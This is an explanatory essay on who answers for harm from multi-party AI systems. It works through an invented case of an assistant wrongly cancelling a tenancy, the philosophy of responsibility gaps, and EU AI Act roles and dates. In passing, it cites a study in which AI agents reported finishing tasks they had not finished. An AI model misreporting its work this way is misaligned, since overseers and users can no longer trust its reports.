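# Who answers for harm from a layered AI system: tracing responsibility through what each party arranged

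## The parties in an AI deployment and what each one arranges

A commercial AI system is rarely the work of one company. One organisation trains a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text how to produce more of it. Other companies adapt the model, build a product around it and sell that product. A business that had no part in making the product then uses it with its own customers. Many of these products are now agents, meaning the model can plan several steps and carry them out through other software, such as sending an email, changing a record or making a payment. When an agent causes harm, the injured person faces several organisations, each of which can say the problem started with another.

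*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) follows this chain from the developer of the model, through the companies that adapt it, to the user who runs it. The chain ends with the "recipient", who experiences the AI's action without having helped produce it. One way to find out who answers to the recipient is tracing, which starts from the harm and works back to what each party had set up before anything went wrong, what it knew and controlled at that time, and what its role required of it. Tracing has no single inventor, and its parts come from tort law (the law of civil wrongs), product regulation and research on supply chains.

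### A cancelled tenancy

In an invented case, a letting agency manages 400 flats and uses an AI assistant to answer tenants' emails and maintain the tenancy records. In late July a tenant writes that she is "giving notice" that she will be away for all of August. An employee then tells the assistant to close the tenancies of everyone who has given notice that month, and the assistant closes hers too. The records software automatically advertises the flat, and somebody rents it. When the tenant comes home, her key no longer works. Closing the record did not legally end her tenancy, but a stranger is now living in her flat and she is paying for a hotel.

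Reed and colleagues distinguish "goal autonomy", which only the human user has, from "solution autonomy", which the agent has. The employee supplied a goal, and the software worked out which tenancies it covered and how to close them. So nobody chose to cancel her tenancy in particular, but the cancellation could not have happened without choices that many people had made earlier.

### What each party sets up

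The **model developer** trains and releases the model. It chooses the training data, tests the model, decides who may use it and on what terms, and shapes behavior such as how readily the model stops to ask a question. Suppose that early testers found the questions annoying, so the developer trained the model to do routine jobs without asking. Such choices can affect many applications built on the model. *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide for lawmakers (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), points out that applications can inherit a security weakness from the underlying model.

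A **fine-tuner** trains an existing model further, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. In the letting case, a specialist firm trained the model on thousands of letting agents' emails, in which "giving notice" nearly always meant moving out.

The **integrator** builds a product or agent on someone else's model. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, lists the parts of an agent besides the model: standing instructions, memory, tools, the protocols that connect them, controls such as required human approval, and logs. When the product is bought from a vendor, the integrator will have chosen most of these. In this case, the integrator left out a confirmation step before cancellations because the records software already had one.

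That software belongs to a **tool provider**, a party whose service, interface or data an AI system can call or act on. Tool providers decide what each login permits, whether a change takes effect at once and whether anyone can undo it. This provider's confirmation box appeared only on the web page that staff use, so requests from other programs went through without confirmation. Curl and Rozenshtein describe shopping sites, gig-work sites and social networks as the last major chokepoint before harm occurs, but add that these platforms often cannot tell whether a request comes from a person or an agent.

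In the EU AI Act, the **deployer** is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, which here is the letting agency. The agency chose the task, the people the system would act on, the accounts it could reach and the staff who would watch it. It gave the assistant the same access rights as a clerk.

The last party is the **user**, who gives the system its instructions in a particular case. The user controls the wording and can often check the result with little effort. The employee's instruction would have been clear enough to a colleague, who would not have taken the tenant's email seriously.

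The tenant set up nothing. Her email was ambiguous, but she had no reason to think that software would act on it.

Some lists include more parties. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that explains how English law applies to new technology, published a legal statement on liability for AI harms. Whittaker, a member of the group's panel of experts, summarises it in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* and names data providers and hosting suppliers among the participants. Curl and Rozenshtein start their list with chip makers. These suppliers can matter, but they seldom make a choice that bears on one cancelled tenancy.

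### Arrangements

An arrangement is anything a party set up beforehand that shaped what the AI system could or would do. It may be a design, change, permission, instruction, safeguard or contract, or the omission of one.

"Could" and "would" are both in the definition because they depend on different choices. IMDA calls the range of actions open to an agent its "action-space", which depends on the agent's tools and its permissions to use them. It calls how far the agent can decide how to pursue a goal its "autonomy", which depends on the agent's instructions and on how closely people are involved. An assistant with read-only access to the tenancy records could not have closed the tenancy, however badly it misread the email. If it had full access but a person had to approve every cancellation, it could still have proposed closing the tenancy, but a clerk would have had a chance to catch the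 mistake.

Omissions complicate the definition, because people with no connection to the letting agency's assistant also failed to add a confirmation step to it. An omission is worth tracing only when the party could have supplied what was missing and its role called for it to do so. The integrator meets both conditions and the tool provider perhaps does, but the tenant's neighbour does not.

One company can hold several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, trains its GPT models and also runs ChatGPT, which it built on them. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), an explainer for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, distinguishes systems that a company builds in-house, those that rely on another company's model through a programming interface, and those that a supplier builds or fine-tunes for a customer. A letting agency that built everything itself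 would be developer, integrator and deployer at once, and could not blame a supplier. Several companies can also share a role. Reed and colleagues note that several may adapt the same model, one after another or side by side.

Anyone who reads the literature will also trip over the word "deployer". The same company has different names in different works:

| Position | EU AI Act | Reed and colleagues | Curl and Rozenshtein | IMDA |
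|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains the model | provider | developer | model developer | model developer |
| Builds a product on the model | provider | deployer | application deployer | system provider or app developer |
| Puts the product to use in its business | deployer | user | end user | deployer |
| Gives the instructions | no separate role | user | end user | end user |

*Where Accountability Lives* (2026), a study of AI coding tools, uses "provider" for the vendor that publishes the tool and "user" for the customer bound by its terms. Under the Act, that customer is the deployer. Because these terms vary, "the deployer should bear the loss" can mean that the software company should bear it or that the letting agency should, depending on who wrote it.

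### What "responsible" can mean

**Causing** a harm is the weakest sense of the word. English courts generally start with the "but for" test, asking whether the loss would have happened without the party's act or omission. According to Whittaker, they may also ask whether a party "materially contributed" to the damage, which helps when nobody can show what would otherwise have happened. In the letting case, nearly everyone meets the "but for" test. The tenancy would probably have been saved by any one of a model more inclined to ask questions, a confirmation box that covered requests from software, a narrower login, a more careful instruction or a differently worded email from the tenant. Causation rules out the parties who made no difference, but it does little to distinguish among the rest.

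A party is **answerable** when others can justifiably demand that it explain and defend its conduct, whether or not it is to blame. The tool provider must explain why its confirmation box did not cover requests from other programs, and its explanation may be perfectly good. **Blame** also implies that the party acted badly given what it knew or should have known.

**Liability** is a legal duty to compensate. Outside contract, it usually arises from negligence, which means that a party owed a duty of care, fell below the required standard, and thereby caused foreseeable harm. Under strict liability, a party must pay even if it took every reasonable care. The main example is a manufacturer's liability for defective products. A product is defective, roughly, when it is less safe than people are entitled to expect.

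Strict liability would do little for the tenant under present English law. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026), another summary of the Taskforce's statement, explains that strict liability covers only death, personal injury and damage to private property, and only where the AI is part of a physical product. A hotel bill caused by office software meets neither condition. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, by contrast, extends strict liability to software. In English law, a loss generally stays with whoever suffered it if nobody is at fault and no contract promises otherwise. The tenant is better placed than many recipients because she at least has a tenancy agreement to rely on.

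She cannot sue the assistant, because an AI system has no legal personality in English law. Whittaker adds that for the same reason nobody can be vicariously liable for it, in the way an employer is for an employee's wrongs. Her claim has to rest on something a person or an organisation did. Curl and Rozenshtein describe a California statute, AB 316, that prevents a defendant from disclaiming responsibility by arguing that an AI agent acted autonomously.

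A **regulatory duty** is an obligation that a public authority enforces, often before anyone is harmed. A breach may lead to a fine or an order but no compensation for the victim. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this argument, saying that an organisation that deploys such a system and uses its output takes on regulatory responsibility for it.

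### Knowledge in one place, control in another

The harm in the cancelled tenancy came from a combination of choices, none of which looks outrageous on its own. The developer, the fine-tuner and the agency each did something that many sensible firms would do. Some of the choices can still be criticized. For example, the integrator would have noticed that no confirmation box appeared if it had tested a single cancellation.

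Reed and colleagues treat this as a general feature of AI supply chains. Developers know the limitations and failure modes of their models but not how customers will use them. The companies that adapt a model are often smaller and less technically capable than its developer, yet they shape it for the settings where harm occurs. Users know their own purposes best but may not know about faults found further up the chain. Sometimes commercial confidentiality keeps that information from being shared, and sometimes the party that created a risk has not noticed it. Some risks arise only when parts from different suppliers interact, so nobody could have found them by examining one part.

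Other work supports the diagnosis for fine-tuning and for agents. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) observe in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that fine-tuning a model requires no knowledge of how it was built, and its builders need not know that it will be fine-tuned or why. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) likewise notes that a model's developer cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only with an agent's particular design, tools and operating environment.

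Responsibility should not pass automatically to whoever is closest to the victim. *Regulating AI Agents* also describes risks that are better handled in the model, such as the reproduction of sensitive training data, where separate safeguards in every product would be less reliable. Brown warns that small firms serving customers directly may lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which treats an AI system as a stack of layers controlled by different parties, argues that recording a company as owner of the finished system does not make it responsible for layers it cannot control.

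This is a problem for the law because, as Reed and colleagues explain, regulation assumes that the responsible party can both foresee a risk and act on it. If those abilities belong to different parties, perhaps nobody qualifies. In a July 2025 discussion paper, the Law Commission of England and Wales raised concerns about cases in which "no natural or legal person is liable" for harms an AI system causes (quoted in PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges*). Matthew Lavy, the barrister who led the drafting of the Taskforce's statement, was less worried. He told the Law Gazette that in practice there is "someone who has decided to deploy AI for the purpose".

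Lavy is right that there is nearly always somebody to start with, and in the letting case it is the agency. But deciding to use AI is not careless in itself, so in negligence the tenant would still have to show what the agency did wrong. If it did little wrong, she must go further up the chain, to companies she has never heard of and whose testing records she has not seen.

Reed and colleagues would hold the regulated business that uses the AI primarily responsible, while also allocating responsibility according to each actor's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent the harm. This seems sensible, but they point out that tying responsibility to knowledge gives parties a reason to stay ignorant. A letting agency that reviews every cancellation will eventually have records showing that it knew about the problem, while an agency that never reviews them can truthfully say it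 didn't know. Tracing responsibility therefore has to include what each party's role required it to find out, as well as what it happened to know.

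## Why a party answers for what it arranged

Everyone involved in the cancelled tenancy can offer a true defence. The employee never named that tenant, the integrator had never heard of her, and the model developer did not know its model would be used in a letting agency. If people are responsible only for what they foresaw and controlled, apparently nobody is responsible for letting a stranger into her flat.

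Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, after Matthias's argument in *The responsibility gap* (2004). The best reply is that people can answer for the precautions they took or failed to take earlier, even when they had no control over the harmful act.

### The gap

An ordinary machine's operating manual describes what the machine will do and so passes control from the manufacturer to the operator. Someone who uses a candle properly and burns down the house is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because users don't expect candles to explode.

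Machines that learn while in use don't fit this scheme. Matthias imagines a lift that keeps adjusting itself to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The mistake does not prove that anyone built the lift badly either, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such actions to take responsibility for them.

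Systems that stop learning before release raise a similar problem. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Unravelling responsibility for AI* that machine learning lets a system reach a goal without explicit instructions for getting there, so its makers are less certain what it will do.

The argument relies on widely accepted conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most accounts require that a responsible person had a causal connection to the outcome, could consider the possible consequences and was free to act otherwise. But Matthias applies his conditions to the moment when the lift misbehaves. In a footnote he allows that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers. He sets this aside as "a different point", but it is the main one when tracing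 responsibility through what each party arranged.

### From a role to a duty to explain

Some duties come with a position and exist before anything has gone wrong. A driver has to guard against collisions, and a surgeon against injuring patients, whether or not a contract mentions it.

R. A. Duff, a philosopher of criminal law, holds that what people must answer for depends on what they had a duty to guard against. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) use this principle to reframe the gap argument in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. The integrator's responsibility then depends mainly on whether its role required it to guard against wrongful cancellations and what it did about them, and much less on whether it foresaw this particular one.

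Maximilian Kiener argues that a party may have to answer for harm even if it did everything it should have done. He developed this view in *Strict Moral Answerability* (2024) from an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener holds that someone is answerable if they caused or contributed to the harm and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind. The driver meets both conditions, so he owes the family an account of what happened and what care he took, even if they already know that he was careful.

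Kiener borrows the word "strict" from strict liability, which also doesn't require fault. But the lorry driver owes an answer, not compensation, and he can clear himself of blame by showing that he took care.

Kiener's argument for this starts from the legal philosopher John Gardner's observation that a reason still holds after somebody fails to act on it. A parent who had reason to take the children to the beach today, and didn't, now has reason to take them tomorrow or at least to apologise. The driver had reason to keep the child safe. He can no longer do that, and the next best thing includes answering to the parents. If he dismissed the death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would show them disrespect on top of their loss.

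Kiener presents this as the best explanation of what the driver seems to owe, but admits that the argument is not conclusive. It is most convincing for people who resemble the driver. The intuition is weaker when he extends it to engineers, testers, designers and consultants who each made a small contribution to an accident. Most people would expect the integrator to say something to the tenant, but fewer would expect it of a safety consultant who advised the developer two years earlier.

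David Shoemaker, another philosopher of responsibility, rejects the conclusion even for the driver. In his view, people answer for what reflects their judgment, and a faultless driver has no judgment to revise. He adds that a person must have had an opportunity, in the situation, to respond to the reasons against what they were doing, and someone who could not have foreseen the harm had no such opportunity.

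Kiener replies that answerability does require an opportunity to respond to the reasons against a harm, but that this opportunity does not have to come at the last moment. Baum and colleagues adopt this reply. Taking precautions is a way of responding to those reasons, so the driver had the opportunity when he checked his brakes, even if he had none in the second before the collision.

This matters a great deal for AI agents because nearly all the opportunities to prevent harm come early. Nobody at the integrator could have stepped in when the assistant closed the tenancy, but somebody could have tested a cancellation months before.

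### The secretary agent and its four failures

Baum and colleagues give the example of a researcher who leads a group and uses an AI agent as a secretary. The agent sorts her messages, drafts replies, schedules meetings and turns down unimportant requests, handling dozens of items an hour. Approving every item would remove the benefit of having the agent, but if she only reviewed overall patterns from time to time, she would miss much of what she cares about.

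Over one week, the agent declines a number of meetings, each for a decent reason. But students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the meetings it declines are with students who need supervision. The agent also forwards an unpublished manuscript to several people who each have some reason to see it, and after half a dozen such emails, far too many people have the confidential work. She would have objected to both patterns, but she couldn't have seen either from a single email.

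Most of her control therefore has to come before and after the agent acts. Beforehand, she writes what Baum and colleagues call a normative agenda, which covers the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, the values and commitments that should guide it when the rules don't settle what to do, and when it must hand a decision back to her. Afterwards, she checks what the agent did against the agenda and revises the agenda. Baum and colleagues argue that this is how she carries out the duty her role gives her. When something goes wrong, the main question is whether her agenda and checks were good enough for that role.

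They identify four ways in which the process can fail:

- **Specification failure:** the agenda leaves out something that her role required, such as any priority for students. The researcher answers for it.
- **Translation failure:** the agenda is adequate, but the product cannot turn it into a form the agent can use. Perhaps she writes that students come first and the settings accept only a list of blocked senders. The provider answers.
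- **Compliance failure:** the agent has the agenda in a usable form and does something else. The provider answers here too, because making the agent follow the agenda is a matter of product design.
- **Inspection failure:** nobody compares the agent's conduct with the agenda. If the researcher didn't bother to look, she answers. If the product keeps no record that a person could realistically read, the provider does.

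Even when harm happens without any failure, the researcher owes an answer to the student or the colleague whose manuscript leaked. She may be able to justify what happened, or concede that the agenda was wrong and explain why she could not have known. She may also show that the harm fell outside her role or that the agent did not cause it. Otherwise she should acknowledge it or apologise. Blame is appropriate only if she can offer neither a justification nor an excuse.

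In the letting case, the tenant would need to know what the agency had told the assistant about ambiguous emails. If the agency had told it nothing, that looks like a specification failure. If the agency had told it to ask whenever a tenant's meaning was unclear, but fine-tuning had made it certain of the wrong meaning, the product failed. However, "the provider" in this account is a single party, while the tenant faces four suppliers. If the product failed, she would know which side of the contract to look at, but she would still have to trace the failure among the suppliers.

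Baum and colleagues' account also requires products that let people state an agenda as reasons, check the agent's conduct against it and change it promptly. They think the record of deployed agents suggests that current products do not meet these requirements in any demanding sense. One adversarial study they cite found eleven kinds of failure, including agents that reported finishing tasks they had not finished. Baum and colleagues say that deployment should wait if overseers of high-risk agents cannot get what they need. If they are right, deploying too early is itself an arrangement that the deployer must answer for.

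### Why several parties can each answer in full

The researcher and the provider may both have to answer for the same leaked manuscript. Baum and colleagues hold that each is then fully answerable for the leak. They take this from the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who denied that responsibility is divided like a pie, with smaller slices when more people share it.

Kiener illustrates the idea with a car crash. Carol designed software that speeds the car up when the road looks clear, but it occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for clear conditions. Dan, the owner, fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the software accelerates, the tyres slip and the car crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Carol cannot say she caused only part of the crash, because it was a single event and she contributed to all of it. Dan's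 involvement does not excuse her own conduct, so she owes the victims no less of an explanation.

A party's contribution to the harm still matters. Suppose Dan's settings made the car speed up, and Carol's faulty backup system would have done the same if his settings hadn't. The backup never activated, so Carol can truthfully deny causing the crash. Kiener allows that, among people who did contribute, someone with a larger share may have a stronger obligation to answer, and it may be right to approach that person first.

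This seems right for explanations, because one person's explanation does not remove the need for another's. Compensation is different, because the tenant should not be reimbursed for her hotel bill five times, and courts have separate rules for dividing the bill. Baum and colleagues say that compensation is a further question. Answerability lets the tenant question the companies, and their answers may show whether she has a legal claim.

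### Accepting responsibility in advance

The philosophers Champagne and Tonkens proposed closing the gap for autonomous weapons by having somebody volunteer to take responsibility. An officer of sufficient rank would agree in advance, as a condition of the post, to accept blame and punishment for whatever the weapons did.

But blame requires a fault, and an officer's promise does not change whether there was one. An officer who took every care has done nothing blameworthy, even after volunteering, and a careless officer deserves blame even without volunteering.

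Kiener defends a milder version in which suitably placed people make themselves answerable, and so take on a duty to explain. This avoids the problem, because a person can owe an explanation without having done anything wrong. People can take on this duty after the harm, but they must have been involved in building or using the system, since an apology from a stranger would mean little to the tenant. But if volunteering is optional, the people who ought to volunteer may keep quiet.

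Volunteering plays a smaller role under strict answerability. If Kiener is right, the integrator and several other companies already owe the tenant an answer. If the integrator volunteers, the tenant can hold it to account without choosing arbitrarily among them.

### Five questions

These arguments and the ordinary rules of negligence suggest five questions to ask about each party. The integrator in the letting case illustrates them.

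1. **What did the party set up?** It built the assistant and left out a confirmation step. This omission has to have contributed to the harm. The "but for" test usually shows whether it did, but it breaks down when two faults would each have been enough, because each party can say that the loss would have happened anyway. Porter and colleagues recommend asking whether the party's conduct was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm. This test catches both parties.

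2. **What did it know and control at the time?** It controlled the product's design and could have added the step. It believed that the records software would ask for confirmation, and a single test would have shown otherwise. That counts against it, but nothing that came to light only after the harm does.

3. **What did its role require?** A company that builds software with the power to end tenancies should check how it ends them. Porter and colleagues offer criteria for judging whether a duty like this is a fair one. It should be clear, suit the context, be achievable with the support available and not conflict with the party's other duties.

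4. **Was this harm among the risks that the duty covers?** It was, since confirmation steps exist to prevent mistaken cancellations. If the tenant had slipped on ice outside her hotel, the missing step would still have been one of the causes, but preventing falls on ice is no part of its purpose.

5. **Did a later party's free choice displace it?** The employee gave the instruction afterwards, without knowing how the assistant would interpret it. That is not the kind of choice that lets the integrator off.

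So the integrator has to answer, and it will struggle to justify skipping the test. The model developer also contributed by choosing to train the model not to ask questions, but its position is stronger. It knew nothing about tenancies, and its role required it to test the model's general behaviour and warn customers about it. If it did both, it may have a complete answer.

### Objections

**Nobody could have foreseen it.** Tracing appears to assume that a party could foresee the harm when it made its choice. The philosopher Manuel Vargas has argued that people often could not. In one of his examples, a teenager deliberately makes himself callous to be popular, and years later, as a manager, he dismisses employees cruelly without noticing his cruelty. His cruelty results from that choice, but he could hardly have foreseen the dismissals as a teenager.

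For AI agents, the reply is that the duty concerns a kind of harm. The parties needed to foresee that an assistant able to close tenancies would sometimes close the wrong one, not that an email about August would lead to someone losing her flat. Whether a harm was foreseeable then depends largely on how broadly one describes it. Kiener uses broad descriptions, such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian, and a defendant could fairly object that almost anything is foreseeable if the description is vague enough. A sensible limit is that the description should be specific enough to suggest a precaution, as "the assistant closes the wrong tenancy" suggests a confirmation step. "Something goes wrong with the software" is too vague to meet that test.

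What people can foresee also changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts the case of a programmer who released a worm, a program that copies itself, on the internet when worms were new. It spread much faster than he expected, and it was debatable whether he had been negligent. Nobody would now accept the unexpected speed as an excuse. But if even the kind of harm is new, no duty covered it, so responsibility cannot be traced any further and Vargas's objection succeeds.

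H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, in their work on causation in law, held that a later person's free, deliberate and informed act normally breaks the causal link between an earlier act and the harm. If an AI agent's decision counted as such an act, everyone who set the agent up would escape responsibility for the harm.

Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, grants that AI systems act in a minimal sense, as animals do, but assumes, with most philosophers who write on the subject, that they lack the capacities needed for moral responsibility. People who use them are therefore in the same position as people who use an animal as an instrument. Someone who sets a dog on a postman can't escape responsibility by saying that the dog bit him.

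A human's choice, however, can shift responsibility away from some of the other parties. Suppose the employee had known that the tenant was only going on holiday, and had used the assistant to get rid of her. The developer and the fine-tuner could reasonably blame the employee. The agency could not do this as easily, because controlling what staff do with tenancy records is part of its job. Similarly, a decorator whose work includes locking up cannot blame the burglar after leaving a client's front door open.

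If parties answer for what they arranged, they have a reason to arrange oversight that exists only on paper. A written agenda and a schedule of inspections can satisfy a regulator without changing what the agent does. Baum and colleagues say that their account makes such oversight easier to identify but cannot prevent it.

To check whether the agent meets their requirement that its behaviour must change when the agenda does, the agency could change an instruction and see whether the assistant acts differently. For human approvals, Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, says a reviewer needs a comprehensible proposal, familiarity with how the system works, the ability to weigh the moral and legal issues, and enough time. A clerk who approves forty cancellations in ten minutes does not have enough time and probably has little of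 the rest. The second tracing question therefore has to concern the control people actually had, regardless of what control the procedure gives them.

**The nearest human takes the blame.** Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, calls the person blamed a "moral crumple zone" because, like the front of a car, they absorb the impact when a larger system fails. Porter and colleagues discuss the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver was negligent and pleaded guilty to endangerment. Accident investigators also documented engineering failures and a poor safety culture at the company, but prosecutors did not charge Uber's self-driving unit, and only the driver was held criminally liable.

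Tracing should help here, because the same questions apply to every party. The fairness criteria help too. People cannot reliably perform a duty to take over a car instantly after long stretches with nothing to do. An operator of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s, three of whom died, was in a similar position. She had seen so many cryptic error messages, mostly unrelated to patient safety, that she had learned to ignore them. Responsibility for her lapse traces directly to whoever designed the messages.

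The Arizona case also shows the limits of tracing responsibility. Investigators traced the failures to the company, but only the driver was convicted. Even when an analysis correctly identifies who should answer, prosecutors may not bring charges, and victims may not have the money to sue a large firm.

**When everyone shares responsibility for a harm, no one in particular has to answer for it.** Buddeberg, drawing on the philosophers Karl-Otto Apel and Iris Marion Young, argues that people share responsibility for examining how society develops and uses AI, and for questioning the rules themselves. That may well be true, but a tenant with a complaint still wouldn't know whom to write to.

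Kiener acknowledges that his view creates a version of the same problem. When a great many people are answerable, holding all of them to account is impractical, and singling out a few is arbitrary and unjust. Baum and colleagues reply that deciding what order to question people in is a manageable governance task. This is a bit optimistic, as they do not propose an order. The five questions reduce the number of answerable parties by removing those whose duties never covered the harm or whose part a later choice displaced. The tenant can also start with the agency and use its answers to decide whom to question next.

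**The parties' duties depend on one another.** Baum and colleagues leave this problem for later work. Their account covers one person supervising one or more agents. They say it does not yet cover several people who share oversight, agents that negotiate with each other, or an overseer that is an institution. The last exclusion alone rules out the letting agency and most other commercial deployers, and Baum and colleagues have not yet defended extending the account to them.

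It is hard to say what a role required. The integrator was relying on the tool provider's confirmation step, and the tool provider may have assumed that any program connecting to its software would have its own. Each assumption is understandable, but together they left no safeguard. Somebody should have had the job of checking, but the general idea of an integrator or a tool provider does not settle who. Legislation can settle it by assigning the job to a named role.

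## Roles and duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, came into force on 1 August 2024. It assigns duties in advance, according to the role each party plays in supplying or using an AI system. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act, postponing the heaviest duties and changing some of the rules on suppliers' duties to each other.

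A party's duties depend on what the system is for as well as on the party's role. The European Commission's online overview, *AI Act*, lists nine banned practices, such as social scoring. Most of the Act's requirements apply to the next tier down, "high-risk" systems. Other systems face a few transparency rules or no rules at all. *Regulating AI Agents* explains that a system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a product that certain EU safety laws already cover, such as a medical device, or the safety component of such a product. Or its intended use may fall within one of eight areas in the Act's Annex III, which include education, employment and access to essential services. The Commission's example for employment is software that sorts CVs.

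If the letting agency from the cancelled tenancy were in Dublin, the Act would apply to it. But managing private tenancies is not on the Annex III list, so nobody in the chain would have a duty under the high-risk rules to test cancellations or arrange human oversight of them, even though the mistake put a stranger in someone's home. Who should have noticed the missing confirmation box would depend on contracts and negligence law. Hiring is on the list, so it is a better example of how the Act works.

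### Who counts as what

*Article 3*, on the European Commission's website, defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name or trademark, whether or not anyone pays. A company that hires contractors to do all the engineering is still the provider if its name is on the result, and so is a company that builds a system for its own use.

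The deployer, which uses an AI system under its own authority, can be an individual, but personal and non-professional use does not count.

A general-purpose AI model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can go into many different products. A downstream provider is the provider of a system that integrates an AI model, whether the model is its own or somebody else's. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, gives the example of Microsoft's Copilot, which uses OpenAI's GPT model. OpenAI is the model provider and Microsoft is the downstream provider.

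An importer is a person or company in the EU that puts a system on the EU market under the name of someone outside the EU. A distributor is anyone else in the supply chain who makes the system available in the EU, such as a reseller. Article 3 mentions product manufacturers but doesn't define them. *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), a guide by the law firm Steptoe, describes a product manufacturer as a company that supplies an AI system together with its product and under its own name.

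Two of the parties in the letting case have no role of their own in Article 3. The fine-tuner becomes the provider of a new model only if its change is large enough, and the Commission's main test is whether the change used more than a third of the original training compute. The Act mentions the tool provider only as a supplier to another party.

These are the main duties:

| Role | Main duties | Apply from |
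|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Article 53: document the model, give downstream providers the information they need, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data | 2 August 2025 |
| Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | Article 55, on top of Article 53: evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | 2 August 2025 |
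| Provider of a high-risk system, including a downstream provider | Articles 14 and 16: design the system so that people can oversee it, meet the other design requirements, assess conformity before supply, register the system, correct faults | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Article 26: follow the instructions for use, appoint competent overseers, use suitable input data, monitor the system, suspend it if it poses a risk, keep logs | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
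| Importer | Check that the provider has assessed the system, documented it and marked it | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Distributor | Check that the marking, the declaration and the instructions come with the system | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Product manufacturer | The provider's duties, if a high-risk safety component carries its name | 2 August 2028 |

Systemic risk here means large-scale risk from the most capable models. A conformity assessment checks that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Providers of recruitment software do this assessment themselves. They must then draw up a declaration of conformity and attach the CE marking, according to the text of Article 16 in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

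Human oversight needs work from two parties. Under Article 14, the provider has to build a system that a person can understand, override and stop. Under Article 26, the deployer has to assign oversight to competent people and support them, as Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024) summarises. The two duties depend on each other, because stopping a system takes both a stop button and a trained person watching.

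### What applies now

A good deal of the table is not yet in force. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the following dates:

- 2 February 2025: the first eight bans, and a duty on AI literacy.
- 2 August 2025: the duties of general-purpose model providers.
- 2 August 2026: the transparency rules, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. Authorities could also start enforcing the rules that already applied.
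- 2 December 2026: the ninth ban, on systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material. A transition period for marking AI-generated content also ended.
- 2 December 2027: the rules for high-risk systems in the Annex III areas.
- 2 August 2028: the rules for high-risk systems in regulated products.

Articles 14, 16, 25 and 26 are all postponed. A company that ranks job applicants with AI in December 2026 therefore has none of the high-risk duties yet, though data protection and equality law still apply to it. The Omnibus also weakened the literacy duty. Providers and deployers used to have to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to support their staff's learning.

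The EU attributed the delay to late preparation. Providers of high-risk systems are supposed to be able to follow technical standards and be presumed to comply with the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one relevant standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

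A provider that lawfully puts even one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This exemption suits products that stay the same for years. It is harder to predict how long it would protect an AI product whose supplier replaces the underlying model every few months, but a vendor with a recruitment tool has a reason to release it in November 2027 and then avoid significant design changes.

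### How a party becomes the provider

Roles can change after a system is on the market. *Article 25* on the European Commission's website, which includes the 2026 amendments, sets out three ways in which a distributor, importer, deployer or anyone else becomes the provider of a high-risk system:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A contract can allocate the duties differently in this case.
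2. It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, roughly a change that the original assessment did not plan for and that affects compliance or purpose, and the system remains high-risk.
3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk. General-purpose systems such as chatbots are expressly included.

Imagine a haulage company with sixty employees in the spring of 2028, when the recruitment rules apply. Its role depends on what it sets up:

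| What the company does | Its role |
|---|---|
| Writes job adverts with a general chatbot | Deployer, with very few duties |
| Buys recruitment software and ranks drivers' applications with it | Deployer of a high-risk system |
| Sells the same software to other hauliers under its own name | Provider |
| Alters the software so that it rejects applicants by itself, which the vendor never planned for | Probably provider |
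| Pastes the applications into the general chatbot and asks for the best twenty | Probably provider |

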